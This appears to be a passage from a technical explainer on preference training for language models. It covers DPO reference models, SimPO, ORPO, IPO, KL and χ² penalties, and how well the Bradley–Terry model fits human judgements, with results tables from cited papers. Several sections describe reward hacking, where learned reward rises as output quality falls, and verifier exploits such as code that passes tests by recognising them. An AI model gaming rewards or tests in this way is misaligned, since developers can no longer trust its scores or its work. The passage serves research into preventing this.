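This comparison makes sense only between equally specific things, such as two short answers, or all the ways of saying yes and all the ways of saying no. Any particular long text is improbable, even an ordinary one. If each token of a 100-token answer has a probability of 0.8, the whole answer has a probability of about two in ten billion.

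The reference model also keeps nonsense out of the target distribution. If we replaced it with a uniform distribution over the 10^470 possible sequences of 100 tokens, and all but one good answer were nonsense with a reward of zero, that answer would need a reward of about 1,082β to get half the probability. A language model gives nonsense negligible weight before any reward is applied.

### Choosing a different reference model

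Liu, Liu and Cohan (2024), in *Understanding Reference Policies in Direct Preference Optimization*, measured how much DPO depends on this choice. They trained two 7-billion-parameter models, Tulu 2 and one from the Mistral family, on UltraFeedback. They first kept the starting model as the reference and varied β. The table shows length-corrected win rates on AlpacaEval 2. The last column shows how often the Mistral policy gives the preferred response the higher probability on held-out pairs.

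| β | Mistral | Tulu 2 | Mistral, pairs in the right order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before DPO | 7.57% | 8.50% | 43.5% |
| 0.1 | 14.03% | 9.38% | 49.5% |
| 0.05 | 13.29% | 9.96% | 51.3% |
| 0.02 | 16.06% | 10.46% | 54.4% |
| 0.01 | 16.25% | 7.86% | 60.5% |
| 0.005 | 12.36% | unusable output | 70.4% |

Both models did best with β well below 0.1, the value used to train Zephyr and the original Tulu 2 chat model, but the best setting was close to the point of failure. A small β lets the policy reverse the reference model's ranking of a pair of responses, but it also concentrates large changes on a few tokens. The token that ends a response lost the most probability, so the outputs grew longer.

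Liu and colleagues then kept the starting models but used stronger models as the reference. The table shows the best score over several values of β.

| Reference model | Its own score | Mistral policy | Tulu 2 policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| The starting model | 7.57% or 8.50% | 16.25% | 10.46% |
| Mistral 7B Instruct v0.2 | 20.55% | 20.25% | 7.85% |
| Llama 3 70B Instruct | 34.40% | 15.37% | 11.17% |

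A stronger reference helped only when it came from the same family as the policy, as with Llama 3 and Tulu 2, which is built on Llama 2. These two models split text into different tokens, but this did not prevent a gain, because the DPO loss needs only the probability of each complete response. *sDPO* (2024) also found that a stronger model is not always a better reference. In its tests, a 7-billion-parameter model that had already been through preference training made a better reference than a much stronger 70-billion-parameter model.

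Part of the gain probably comes from imitating the stronger reference model. The training target is a reweighted version of the reference, so a policy that starts from a different model has to move towards the reference. In these runs the best β rose to 1, which keeps the target close to the reference, and the Mistral policy ended up performing about as well as its reference.

### Updating the reference during training

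A developer can also let the reference model follow the policy during training. Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues (2024), in *Learn Your Reference Model for Real Good Alignment*, tried two ways of doing this with DPO, which they called TR-DPO, for "trust region". The soft update moves the reference model's weights part of the way towards the policy's at every training step. The hard update replaces the reference model with a copy of the policy at fixed intervals, such as every 32 or 512 steps.

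Updating the reference model to the newly trained policy changes the target. If the first round of training reached its optimum, the second round would reweight that optimum again, giving π_ref exp(2r/β) after normalisation, which is the original target with β halved. In the three-response example at β = 1, a second round would raise the probability of C from 0.529 to 0.801, and further rounds would lead to a policy that always answers C. The number of updates therefore determines how far the policy moves, as β did before.

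Starting from the base version of Llama 3 8B, Gorbatovski and colleagues reported AlpacaEval 2 win rates of 27.3 per cent with soft updates to the reference model and 27.7 with hard updates, compared with 18.2 for DPO. They took the DPO figure from another group's paper, but Yuan, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Mismatch within Reference-Based Preference Optimization*, later ran both methods and also found a large gap, 31.8 per cent with updates against 24.3 for DPO. Results were more mixed with older Pythia models. Across three model sizes and two tasks, GPT-4 preferred the hard-update version to DPO in five of six comparisons, but the soft-update version in only three.

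Updating the reference worked better than lowering β directly in the experiments of Gorbatovski and colleagues, though the two should work equally well if updating amounts to lowering β. At large KL divergences from the original model, GPT-4 rated the responses from TR-DPO higher than those from DPO. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) made a closer comparison in reinforcement learning, lowering β on a schedule that gave each round the same optimal policy as resetting the reference would. The schedule beat a fixed β but did not match the resets. The paper attributes the difference to each reset holding the policy near the region where the reward model had proved good in the previous round. Since both methods have the same optimal policy in every round, the advantage of resetting must come from the path that training takes.

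Resetting the reference model also weakens its constraint on training. *What Broke & Why* advises against updating the reference every hundred steps or so unless the algorithm is designed for a moving one, because the KL divergence then no longer measures distance from the base model. It recommends keeping the base model as the reference and raising β or stopping earlier.

### Pairs that the reference model ranks wrongly

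DPO's loss depends on how far the policy has moved from the reference model, but users receive text from the policy alone. Yuan and colleagues studied the pairs where this matters most, in which the reference model gives the rejected response the higher probability. Suppose the reference model gives the preferred response a log-probability 3 lower than the rejected one, and training has reduced the difference to 1. At β = 1, the DPO gap u is 2 and the weight on the pair has fallen to 0.119. The pair now contributes little to training, even though the policy is still 2.7 times as likely to give the rejected response.

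A better reference model reduces the problem but does not remove it. A reference model that had already been through preference training still gave the rejected response the higher probability in about 45 per cent of UltraFeedback's training pairs. Yuan and colleagues therefore changed the loss to HyPO, which sets the reference model's log-probability gap to zero in such pairs and otherwise leaves DPO unchanged.

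In a controlled comparison on Llama 3 8B, training with HyPO put 60.4 per cent of held-out pairs in the right order, compared with 55.9 per cent for DPO. The headline results are harder to attribute to the changed loss, because they also use a stronger reference model and an added margin. Averaged over two versions of Llama 3 and two measures, the full recipe beat DPO by 8.9 points, of which the changed loss alone accounts for 4.7.

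Whether DPO's behaviour on these pairs is a fault depends on the aim. The target distribution leaves many pairs in the reference model's order, since a small difference in reward should not overturn a large difference in prior probability. HyPO does not train towards this target. If we train at β = 1 on unlimited comparisons of A and C alone, DPO makes C 2.96 times as probable as A, which is the target's ratio. HyPO makes it 6.8 times as probable, close to the 7.39 that a uniform reference would give. Yuan and colleagues concede that when a label is wrong and the reference model is right, their change may amplify the error.

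### Losses without a reference model

SimPO removes the reference model altogether. Meng, Xia and Chen (2024), in *SimPO*, score a response by its average log-probability per token. For responses of n_w and n_l tokens, the loss for a pair is

−log σ( (β/n_w) log π(y_w|x) − (β/n_l) log π(y_l|x) − γ ),

where γ is a margin by which the preferred response should win. Typical values of β are 2 to 2.5, but dividing by length makes them comparable to 0.02 to 0.025 in DPO for responses of 100 tokens.

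Meng and colleagues tested SimPO on four starting models, tuning the settings for every method. It beat DPO on AlpacaEval 2 by 3.8 to 6.4 points after length correction. When they removed the division by length, the win rate of the model they had trained from Mistral's base version fell from 21.5 to 11.9 per cent, below DPO's 15.1, and the model wrote long, repetitive text. With γ set to zero, its win rate was 16.8 per cent. When Liu and colleagues dropped the reference from DPO and changed nothing else, their Mistral policy also did worse, scoring 12.84 per cent compared with 16.25 for DPO, and its responses were twice as long.

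ORPO, which Hong, Lee and Thorne (2024), in *ORPO*, introduced, also avoids the separate stage of imitation training that usually precedes DPO. They had noticed that imitating only the preferred responses raises the probability of the rejected ones too, because both are in the same general style. ORPO therefore adds a second term to the imitation loss:

−λ log σ( log [ P_w/(1 − P_w) ] − log [ P_l/(1 − P_l) ] ),

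where P_w and P_l are the length-normalised probabilities of the two responses and λ sets the weight of the term. If P_w is 0.6 and P_l is 0.4, the odds are 1.5 and 0.67, and the ratio of 2.25 gives this term a value of 0.37λ. The imitation loss provides the restraint, by tying the policy to the preferred responses in the data instead of to a model.

A 7-billion-parameter Mistral model trained with ORPO scored 12.2 per cent on AlpacaEval 2, compared with 11.0 for Zephyr, which used DPO. But Zephyr's β was 0.1, well above the best value Liu and colleagues found. When Meng and colleagues tuned both methods, ORPO did worse than DPO on all four starting models, by 0.4 to 11.8 points.

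Comparisons across papers are unreliable here. For Mistral models with the same kind of training, three groups report DPO scores of 15.1, 16.25 and 22.6 per cent, a wider spread than most of the differences between methods. The fairest comparison between removing the reference and updating it therefore uses a single set of experiments. The table shows length-corrected AlpacaEval 2 win rates from Yuan and colleagues, with the full HyPO recipe in the last column.

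| Starting model | DPO | TR-DPO | SimPO | HyPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, from base | 22.6% | 24.9% | 27.3% | 32.8% |
| Mistral 7B Instruct | 35.1% | 36.5% | 38.4% | 38.9% |
| Llama 3 8B, from base | 24.3% | 31.8% | 30.7% | 34.7% |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 40.9% | 46.7% | 46.0% | 49.5% |

On Mistral, removing the reference model worked better than updating it, while on Llama, updating it worked slightly better. Both beat a frozen reference in every comparison, so freezing the reference does not seem necessary when training on a fixed set of chat preferences.

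SimPO policies also stay fairly close to their starting point, even though the loss has no penalty for moving away from it. Meng and colleagues attribute this to small learning rates, varied training data and the tendency of large models to retain what they have already learned. They saw no collapse in well-tuned runs, but warn that without a reference model, a policy could in principle reach a low loss while its output degenerates.

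### Entropy in place of the penalty

Liu and colleagues proved that DPO without its reference model corresponds to maximising reward plus β times the policy's entropy. Çağatan and Akgün extended the argument to SimPO in *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF* (2025). The derivation follows DPO's with a uniform base measure, so the optimal policy is proportional to exp(r/β). SimPO's division by length and its margin γ are practical additions that do not follow from the derivation.

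They then asked whether the entropy objective also works in reinforcement learning, where the policy writes new responses throughout training. They used the RLOO algorithm to train Pythia models of three sizes to summarise Reddit posts, with either a KL penalty or an entropy bonus. They divided the bonus by response length to stop the policy from increasing it by writing longer responses.

With the KL penalty, training was stable at a learning rate of 10⁻⁶ for all three sizes. With the entropy bonus, the outcome depended on size and learning rate:

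| Model | Learning rate 10⁻⁶ | Learning rate 10⁻⁷ | Learning rate 5 × 10⁻⁸ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1B | reward rises, quality falls | stable | not tested |
| 2.8B | not tested in the main runs | reward rises, quality falls | reward rises, quality falls |
| 6.9B | reward rises, quality falls | stable | not tested |

The entropy bonus does not explain the smallest model's stable runs, since that model did about as well without it. The 2.8-billion-parameter model failed with all six bonus sizes. Penalising entropy instead prevented failure in the smallest model at the higher learning rate, but not in the middle model. Each setting was run only once, so the middle model's odd results may be partly chance.

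The two objectives differ by one term. Subtracting the KL penalty is the same as adding the entropy bonus and the average log-probability of the policy's outputs under the reference model. This log-probability term falls when the policy moves towards text that is improbable under the reference model, so it discourages such moves. The entropy bonus doesn't, because it rewards variety even when the text is strange.

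This is consistent with SimPO's results. SimPO trains on a fixed dataset of responses, so the policy cannot search for new text that exploits a reward model. The learning rate still matters. When Çağatan and Akgün trained the smallest Pythia model with SimPO, it failed at every margin they tried with a learning rate of 10⁻⁶, which suits DPO, but did well at 2 × 10⁻⁷.

### Errors in a learned reward

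The failure in the table is over-optimisation, in which the learned reward keeps rising while the responses get worse. It happens because a reward model's scores are reliable only on text like its training data. Stiennon and colleagues had seen it in summarisation before Leo Gao and colleagues studied it systematically in 2022.

Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, argue that the KL penalty is too weak to prevent this. Suppose the comparisons come from the reference model and e(y) is the error in the learned reward of y. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality,

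Σ π(y) e(y) ≤ √C × √( Σ π_ref(y) e(y)² ), where C = Σ π(y)² / π_ref(y).

The left side is how much the policy's average reward is overstated. The first square root depends on how well the reference model's responses cover the policy's. The second is the typical error on the reference model's responses, which more data can reduce. C is the average of π/π_ref over the policy's responses, and it equals one plus the χ² divergence, another measure of distance between distributions. The KL divergence averages the logarithm of the same ratio over the same responses.

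The KL and χ² divergences can differ enormously. Suppose the reference model gives a flawed response once in a million samples, and training raises its probability to 10 per cent while scaling down all other responses equally. The KL divergence is then only 1.06, but the χ² divergence is about 10,000. If the typical error on the reference model's responses is 0.1, then under the inequality the policy's reward can be overstated by as much as 10. It is overstated by that much if the flawed response has an error of 100 and the others have none, and a dataset of a few thousand comparisons would almost never reveal that error.

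Huang and colleagues built a variant of DPO, χPO, around a penalty that combines both divergences. Write z for π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x). If the penalty is β times the KL divergence plus half the χ² divergence, setting the derivative of the objective to zero gives

r(x,y) = β ( z + log z ) + a constant for the prompt.

The constant cancels in each pair, as β log Z(x) does in DPO, so only the formula for the implicit reward changes. The optimal policy no longer reweights the reference model exponentially. A response with a reference probability of one in a million now needs a reward advantage of about 500,000β, instead of 13.8β, to become as likely as a response with a reference probability near 1.

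They prove that the amount of data χPO needs depends on how well the reference model covers the policy we want to match, whereas methods that use only KL can need coverage of every policy they might choose. The guarantee assumes that preferences follow the Bradley–Terry model and that response pairs are drawn from the reference model, but UltraFeedback does not meet the second assumption. The stronger penalty also blocks rare responses that are truly better, so it is more suitable when we doubt the reward than when we want to find such responses. Çağatan and Akgün report that they could not reproduce the χ² results.

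*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) shows that KL fails completely when the error in the reward is heavy-tailed, meaning that large errors become rare more slowly than any exponential. Suppose the reference model produces a response with an error of at least R with probability 1/R². For R = one million, that is one in 10^12. A policy that gives such responses a probability of 0.001 gains 1,000 in average reward at a KL divergence of only 0.02, and 99.9 per cent of its output is unchanged. This probability equals 1/√R. If we keep it at 1/√R as R grows, the gain in average reward is √R, which rises without limit, while the divergence shrinks towards zero. The extra reward comes entirely from error, so the policy is no more useful than the reference model.

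If the error in the reward is heavy-tailed, the partition function Z(x), which is the average of exp(r/β) over the reference model's responses, is infinite for every β, so the target distribution does not exist. Kwa and colleagues show that if the error is light-tailed, the optimal policy can become arbitrarily useful as the KL penalty is relaxed. They searched existing reward models for extreme scores and found results consistent with light tails, but they warn that future sources of reward may differ.

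Another approach is to repair the reward instead of restraining the policy. In *Energy-Based Reward Models for Robust Language Model Alignment*, Lochab and Zhang (2025) add a small energy-based model to a trained reward model. The added model uses noise contrastive estimation to learn which scores are plausible for a response, given the reward model's internal representation of it. When the system scores a new response, it moves the original score to the most plausible one. On a benchmark of preference judgements, average accuracy rose from 42.7 to 46.0 per cent, with the largest gain, six points, on harmlessness. Lochab and Zhang report that this delays reward hacking in reinforcement learning, so some restraint on the policy is still useful.

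### Recipes without a KL term

When a program checks the answers, there is no reward model whose training data the outputs could drift away from, which weakens the main reason to keep the model close to the reference. Researchers at ByteDance and Tsinghua University dropped the KL term from DAPO, their widely copied 2025 recipe. They argued that a model learning to produce long chains of thought has to move far from its starting point anyway. Dropping the term also saves the memory and computation needed to run the reference model.

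Dropping the penalty has only a limited effect on the target. With rewards of 0 and 1, a small β already makes the target close to the reference model restricted to correct answers. At β = 0, every distribution over correct answers is equally good, so the objective no longer determines their relative odds. The experiments on mode collapse showed that training often fails to preserve the reference model's odds even with the penalty.

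Without a KL term, several other things limit drift. Training starts from the base model and takes a limited number of small steps. In methods like GRPO, a group of answers that are all right or all wrong produces no update, so learning slows as the model solves more of its problems reliably. Clipping also removes the incentive to change a token's probability by more than about 20 per cent relative to the policy that generated the text. But this limit moves with the policy, so changes can compound. A probability that grows by 20 per cent per round is about a million times larger after 76 rounds. In the experiments of Çağatan and Akgün, even a clipping range of 0.0001 did not stop the 2.8-billion-parameter model from over-optimising.

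Checks can also be wrong, for example when a program accepts code that passes the tests by recognising them. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) proves that a KL penalty keeps such exploits rare if they are rare under the reference model and the policy stays close to it. But the penalty only limits how far the policy moves. It can't direct the policy towards correct answers, because its formula contains no information about which accepted answers are correct. The bound also loosens quickly as the policy moves away from the reference model. At a KL divergence of 6.2, an exploit with a reference probability of one in a million can make up half of all responses.

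Advice in 2026 is divided. *What Broke & Why* recommends a β of at least 0.001. It describes runs in which the reward rises steadily while the KL divergence grows and held-out performance falls, typically between steps 100 and 300. Zhang keeps a KL term but measures it from the copy of the policy that generated each episode. This removes the need for a separate reference model, but it also means the policy is no longer compared with a fixed model.

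A β of 0.001 only weakly restrains exploitation. The penalty reaches 0.1 only when the KL divergence reaches 100, so it discourages drift that doesn't raise the reward, but an exploit that raises the reward from 0 to 1 still gains more than the penalty subtracts.

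## Do human judgements fit the exponential model?

Training on human comparisons uses an exponential in two places. The target distribution reweights the reference model by exp(r/β), which is a design choice. The other exponential is in the Bradley–Terry model, which is a claim about people. It assumes that a single reward underlies their choices and that the odds of their choosing the lower-reward response fall exponentially as the difference in reward grows. Maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning makes a similar assumption about how people act when they demonstrate a task.

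### From acting to judging

In inverse reinforcement learning, the exponential model describes how often an expert makes each choice. If one route has a reward 2 higher than another, the expert takes it 7.4 times as often, and a policy with the same odds imitates the expert, including the mistakes. In preference training, the same gap means that a judge comparing two texts picks the text with the higher reward 88 per cent of the time. The judge wrote neither text, so these choices give no evidence about how often a good writer would produce each one. That information has to come from the reference model and β.

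Noise in a judge's choices also means something different from noise in an expert's behaviour. If the model of the expert is right, mistakes that lose a lot of reward are rare, so the frequency of a mistake is evidence of how much reward it loses. But a judge's errors depend on how easy a difference is to see. Suppose 95 per cent of judges reject a text with a spelling mistake, but only 60 per cent reject one with the wrong dose of a drug, because the others don't notice. The fitted reward gaps are log(0.95/0.05) = 2.94 for the spelling and log(0.6/0.4) = 0.41 for the dose. At β = 1, with equal reference probabilities, the odds under the target are 19 to 1 for correct spelling and only 1.5 to 1 for the correct dose. Changing β rescales both gaps but can't reverse their order.

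### When one response always wins

Under the Bradley–Terry model, a response that wins every comparison must have an infinite reward advantage. Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024), in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, point out that the target then gives the loser a probability of zero, whatever the value of β. Unanimous results are common in small samples. If 80 per cent of people prefer one response, three labels will all favour it about half the time, and a single label is always unanimous. *Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation* (2024) adds that a larger β can slow the policy's movement towards this extreme, but does not change the end point.

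Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues trace the problem to the log-odds. Raising a win rate from 99 to 99.9 per cent adds as much to the reward as raising it from 50 to 91 per cent. Their alternative, identity preference optimization (IPO), uses the win rate itself as the reward. Let W(y) be the average chance that people prefer y to a response drawn from some fixed comparison distribution. The optimal policy is

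π(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) exp( W(y)/β ) / Z(x).

This is still an energy-based model, but W(y) lies between 0 and 1, so training can't change the odds between two responses by more than a factor of exp(1/β). Suppose two responses start with equal probability and one always beats the other. If a response compared with itself counts as a tie, their win rates against an even mixture of the two are 0.75 and 0.25. IPO then gives the winner a probability of 0.622 at β = 1 and 0.993 at β = 0.1, while DPO's optimum gives it 1 in both cases.

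The practical loss is simple. With u for the gap between the two implicit rewards, as in DPO, the IPO loss for a labelled pair is proportional to

(u − ½)².

For a single judgement, DPO's loss keeps falling as the gap u grows, whereas IPO's loss rises once u passes one half. If a share p of people prefer one response in a pair, the best gap for that pair alone is p − ½ under IPO and log(p/(1 − p)) under DPO.

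According to Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues, infinite reward gaps have been less of a problem in reinforcement learning from human feedback because developers regularise the separate reward model and it underfits the labels. DPO has no separate reward model, so it loses that protection. IPO restores some of it, but *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (2023) notes that the loss restrains only the ratio between the two responses' probabilities, so likelihood displacement is still possible.

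### Preferences that run in circles

Any single reward puts responses in a consistent order. Munos, Valko and colleagues (2023) show in *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* that a group can lack such an order even when each member has one. Their example has three people and three responses, here called K, L and M.

| Person | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | M | K | L |
| 2 | L | M | K |
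| 3 | K | L | M |

Two of the three people prefer K to L, two prefer L to M, and two prefer M to K. If the data contain equal numbers of each comparison, the best-fitting rewards are all equal, and the model predicts an even split for every pair. If K makes up half the responses that people compare, and L and M a quarter each, M gets the highest reward because most people prefer it to K, the most common response. The rewards change even though nobody's preferences have. Munos and colleagues prove that the fitted reward depends on the sampled responses in this way whenever the Bradley–Terry model can't match the preferences exactly.

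They propose training a preference model, which takes two responses and estimates the chance that a person prefers the first. They then look for a policy that no other policy beats more than half the time, which game theorists call a Nash equilibrium. In the example, this policy gives each of the three responses a third of the time. If a policy always gave the same response, one of the other two would beat it by two to one.

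Munos and colleagues also argue that the equilibrium represents diverse opinions better. Suppose 32 per cent of people are of the first kind and 34 per cent are of each of the other two. L now has a slightly higher reward than the others, so a policy that maximises reward always answers L, although 66 per cent of people prefer K to it. The equilibrium changes little, giving K 36 per cent and L and M 32 per cent each. But they compare the equilibrium with reward maximisation without a KL penalty. The fitted rewards here differ by only about 0.05, so at β = 0.1 and with equal reference probabilities, the exponential target would also spread probability over all three responses, with L about 1.7 times as likely as M.

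Average reward and win rate can disagree even when the Bradley–Terry model is exactly right. In another of their examples, one policy earns a reward of 2.20 a third of the time and zero otherwise, for an average of 0.73. A second policy always earns 0.69, yet people prefer its response to the first policy's 50.5 per cent of the time.

With a KL penalty, the equilibrium has the same exponential form as IPO's optimum, except that W(y) is now the win rate against the policy's own responses. The energy therefore depends on the policy and changes during training. The partition function also reappears in one version of the algorithm, which compares the policy's responses with those from a blend of the policy and the initial model. The blend's probabilities are proportional to a product of powers of the two models' probabilities. Normalising them over all responses is infeasible, so Munos and colleagues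 normalise one token at a time, which gives a different distribution.

### Pooling people who disagree

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, use "hidden context" for anything that influences a label but is missing from the reward model's input, such as who the judge was. They prove that when labels depend on hidden context, the fitted reward ranks responses by their Borda count, the average chance that a response is preferred to another. The proof assumes unlimited data, evenly sampled pairs and a reward function that can take any values.

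Suppose 60 per cent of people rank the responses K, L, M and the other 40 per cent rank them L, M, K.

| Response | Wins against K | Wins against L | Wins against M | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| K | – | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| L | 40% | – | 100% | 70% |
| M | 40% | 0% | – | 20% |

L gets the highest reward, although most people prefer K to both alternatives. If we remove M from the data, K gets the highest reward. The pooled choices violate Luce's choice axiom, so the fitted reward depends on M, which nobody ranks first. IPO has the same problem because it also ranks responses by their win rates.

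This also gives judges a reason to lie. If the 60 per cent claimed to prefer M to L, L's average would fall to 40 per cent, M's would rise to 50, and K would win. Siththaranjan and colleagues regard this as a vulnerability. Dai and Fleisig (2024), in *Mapping Social Choice Theory to RLHF*, consider it less pressing than in an election, because there are a huge number of possible responses, each judge sees only a few of them, and the result is a score for every response rather than a single winner. Dai and Fleisig are more concerned that research has concentrated on predicting scores for new responses and mostly ignored how to combine the views of people who disagree.

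A ranking that follows the majority can fail to reflect how much each person has at stake. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that advises American school students on college admissions. Most of its users come from richer families and prefer not to read about the Pell Grant, a government grant for low-income students, so training makes the chatbot mention the grant less. Suppose 80 per cent of users are richer and each loses one unit of benefit from reading about the grant, while each of the others gains ten. Mentioning the grant then raises the average benefit by 1.2 units, but users reject it in 80 per cent of comparisons. If each richer user instead lost ten units and each of the others gained one, the average would fall by 7.8 units but the labels would be the same, so no method can recover the average benefit from these anonymous choices alone.

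As a remedy, Siththaranjan and colleagues estimate a distribution of possible scores for each response instead of a single score. A wide distribution can indicate that judges disagreed or applied different standards, and a developer can then avoid responses that score badly by some of those standards.

### Judging decisions instead of totals

Under the usual model, people compare clips of behaviour by adding up the rewards in each. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2023), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, argue that people judge the quality of the decisions instead. In one of their examples, the first clip shows a car speeding towards a brick wall and ends just before the crash. In the second, a car already heading for the wall escapes with a scrape. The first clip has the higher total reward because the damage has not happened yet, but most people would presumably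 prefer the second.

Their alternative is regret, which measures how far behaviour falls short of the best available. When actions have predictable results,

regret = V*(start) − ( total reward in the clip + V*(end) ),

where V* is the total reward that the best policy would earn from that point on. Suppose the crash costs 100 and the scrape 5. The first car starts safely with V* = 0, earns nothing during the clip and ends with V* = −100, so its regret is 100. The second starts with V* = −5, loses 5 and ends safely, so its regret is zero. For tasks that involve luck, Knox and colleagues use expected values, so a winning lottery ticket still counts as a bad purchase. They prove that unlimited comparisons based on regret identify a reward with the same best policies as the true one, which comparisons based on totals do not always do.

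The change makes no difference to ordinary preference data for chatbots. Two complete answers to the same prompt have the same start, follow predictable steps and run to the end, so V*(start) is the same for both and V*(end) is zero. Lower regret then means higher total reward. The models can differ when people judge unfinished reasoning, parts of a conversation or an agent whose tools may fail.

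DPO's per-token score, r(s,a) + V(s′) − V(s), is the negative of this regret, with soft values in place of V*. Contrastive preference learning (Hejna et al., 2023) builds on the same relationship. It scores a clip by the sum of α log π(a|s) over its actions, where α is a temperature, and trains the policy on pairs of clips without fitting a reward. Cho, Ju and colleagues (2025) object in *Policy-labeled Preference Learning* that this score treats every clip as if the best policy had produced it. For example, a beginner at chess might play a strong opening move and then blunder. The opening move scores well if we assume perfect play afterwards, but less well if we assume the beginner's own play. Their method records which policy produced each clip and lowers the score when that policy's later behaviour departs from the best policy's.

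*A Regret Minimization Framework on Preference Learning in Large Language Models* (Kim, Cho and colleagues, 2026) adapts this idea to text. Its loss, RePO, adds a second term to DPO's log-ratio at each step. This term is the average of log(π/μ) over the later tokens, where π is the policy being trained and μ is the model that generated the response. A step therefore gets a higher score when π assigns the continuation a higher probability.

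### Experiments with people

Few of these objections come with new evidence from human subjects. In 1954 the mathematician Kenneth May reported an early experiment on circular preferences, in which 62 students chose between pairs of imagined marriage partners who differed in intelligence, looks and wealth. The first partner beat the second by 39 votes to 23, the second beat the third by 57 to 5, and the third beat the first by 33 to 29. Seventeen students had individually circular preferences, so the cycle did not come only from pooling the votes. May designed the options so that different traits favoured different partners, so we can't use these results to estimate how often cycles occur in ordinary comparisons of text.

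Knox and colleagues collected human preferences between short clips of behaviour in a grid world, a simple simulated environment where every move had a predictable result. Regret predicted these choices better than total reward did, and the rewards learned using regret led to policies that better matched people's interests. The researchers had taught the participants how the task worked. They suspect that people can judge either decisions or outcomes, and that training or interface design can influence which they judge. Text is a harder case, because a judge may not know what the best continuation would have been.

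Siththaranjan and colleagues used the same Anthropic comparisons as the original DPO dialogue experiment. Some raters chose the more helpful response and others chose the less harmful one, and the researchers trained on both sets without recording which was which. Their method still detected the difference. When they also penalised responses with uncertain scores, the preference model favoured far fewer jailbroken responses, in which a prompt had tricked a language model into complying with a harmful request. This is good evidence that pooling comparisons can hide a conflict between raters. However, the conflict came from the raters' instructions, so the experiment doesn't measure how much people disagree when they follow the same instructions.

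### Experiments with simulated labels

Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues tested IPO on problems with three or four possible actions and no language model. In one test, the data contained one comparison of each pair among three actions, all consistent with a single ranking. DPO ended up choosing the top action whatever the value of β, while IPO stayed close to the reference policy when β was large. They also reported a four-action case in which DPO favoured an action that wins 99 per cent of the time against one rival and 25 per cent against the others, while IPO favoured an action that wins 75 per cent of the time against every rival. With evenly sampled pairs, the exact optimum of each loss favours the action IPO favoured, so this difference must come from the sampling or the optimisation.

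Munos and colleagues trained models to summarise text and used Google's PaLM 2 model as the judge. The best version of Nash learning won 59.8 per cent of its comparisons with ordinary reinforcement learning. A policy trained only to beat the initial model won just 14.8 per cent, so the choice of training opponent matters. Munos and colleagues do not claim that Nash learning is superior, since the two approaches relied on different learned models and they had not tuned the settings.

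Cho and colleagues report significant gains from using regret in simulated robot control. Kim and colleagues tested RePO on Qwen3 models with 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. They built about 16,000 general preference pairs from the outputs of four Qwen models, and about 69,000 math pairs in which a correct solution was always preferred to an incorrect one. The table shows scores in per cent. Arena-Hard measures general chat quality as judged by a model, and the other two are math tests.

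| Test and model | DPO | IPO | KTO | RePO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arena-Hard, 1.7B | 23.4 | 21.9 | 30.4 | 27.1 |
| Arena-Hard, 4B | 44.5 | 47.8 | 63.9 | 60.1 |
| GSM8K, 1.7B | 77.3 | 79.5 | 79.7 | 80.5 |
| GSM8K, 4B | 87.9 | 88.9 | 90.8 | 90.6 |
| MATH, 1.7B | 53.4 | 51.8 | 54.4 | 54.5 |
| MATH, 4B | 56.7 | 58.4 | 67.4 | 65.5 |

RePO beat DPO in all six rows, but KTO beat RePO in four of them, and IPO's advantage over DPO was small and inconsistent. In another experiment in the same paper, on the effect of extra training data, DPO scored 63.7 on MATH with the 4B model, seven points above its score in the table, so the smaller differences mean little. These results may be a reason to train with RePO, but they aren't evidence that people judge by regret, because no person supplied the labels or judged the outputs.

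### Is the right order enough?

Hao Sun and colleagues defend reward models on different grounds in "Rethinking Bradley–Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling" (2024). They argue that a reward model does not need to predict the true probabilities of people's choices, provided it puts responses in the right order. People often use reward models to choose the highest-scoring of several generated responses, and any scores in the right order lead to the same choice.

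The theorem of Siththaranjan and colleagues supports part of this defence. Suppose there is one true reward, and a judge's chance of preferring the better response rises with the difference in reward, but not along the logistic curve. A response with a higher reward is then more likely to be preferred to any given alternative, so it has a higher Borda count. With unlimited, evenly sampled comparisons, the Bradley–Terry fit still ranks the responses correctly, even though its probabilities are wrong.

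The exponential target depends on the size of the gaps between rewards as well as their order. If we change the rewards of A, B and C from 0, 1 and 2 to 0, 1 and 10, picking the best of several responses gives the same result, but at β = 1 the target probability of C rises from 0.529 to 0.9997. The defence therefore works better for selecting responses than for KL-regularised training or DPO, where the size of each gap determines how far the policy moves. The defence also assumes that a right order exists. When preferences are cyclic, there isn't one. When people disagree, somebody has to decide whether the majority, the Borda count or the average benefit should determine the order.

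The simple model is also practical. A reward model based on Bradley–Terry needs only 100 scores to rank 100 responses, whereas comparing every pair takes 4,950 judgements. Such models match roughly 70 per cent of held-out preference labels. Models that compare two responses directly can do better, but some of the remaining error is unavoidable. If people split 70 to 30 on every pair, even a model that always predicts the majority's choice will match only 70 per cent of individual labels. A reward model that predicts held-out labels well can still be over-optimised.

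### When a program checks the answer

Most of these objections disappear when a program gives each answer a reward of 1 or 0. These rewards can't produce a cycle in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. They also differ by at most 1, so β keeps its effect, and the program doesn't pool the opinions of different judges. The exponential in the target is then a design choice that assumes nothing about how people choose.

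The gap is infinite again if developers turn the program's correctness labels into preference pairs, as Kim and colleagues did for math. A correct solution always beats an incorrect one, so β no longer sets a stopping point for DPO. IPO addresses this case by bounding the gap, whether the labels come from people or programs.

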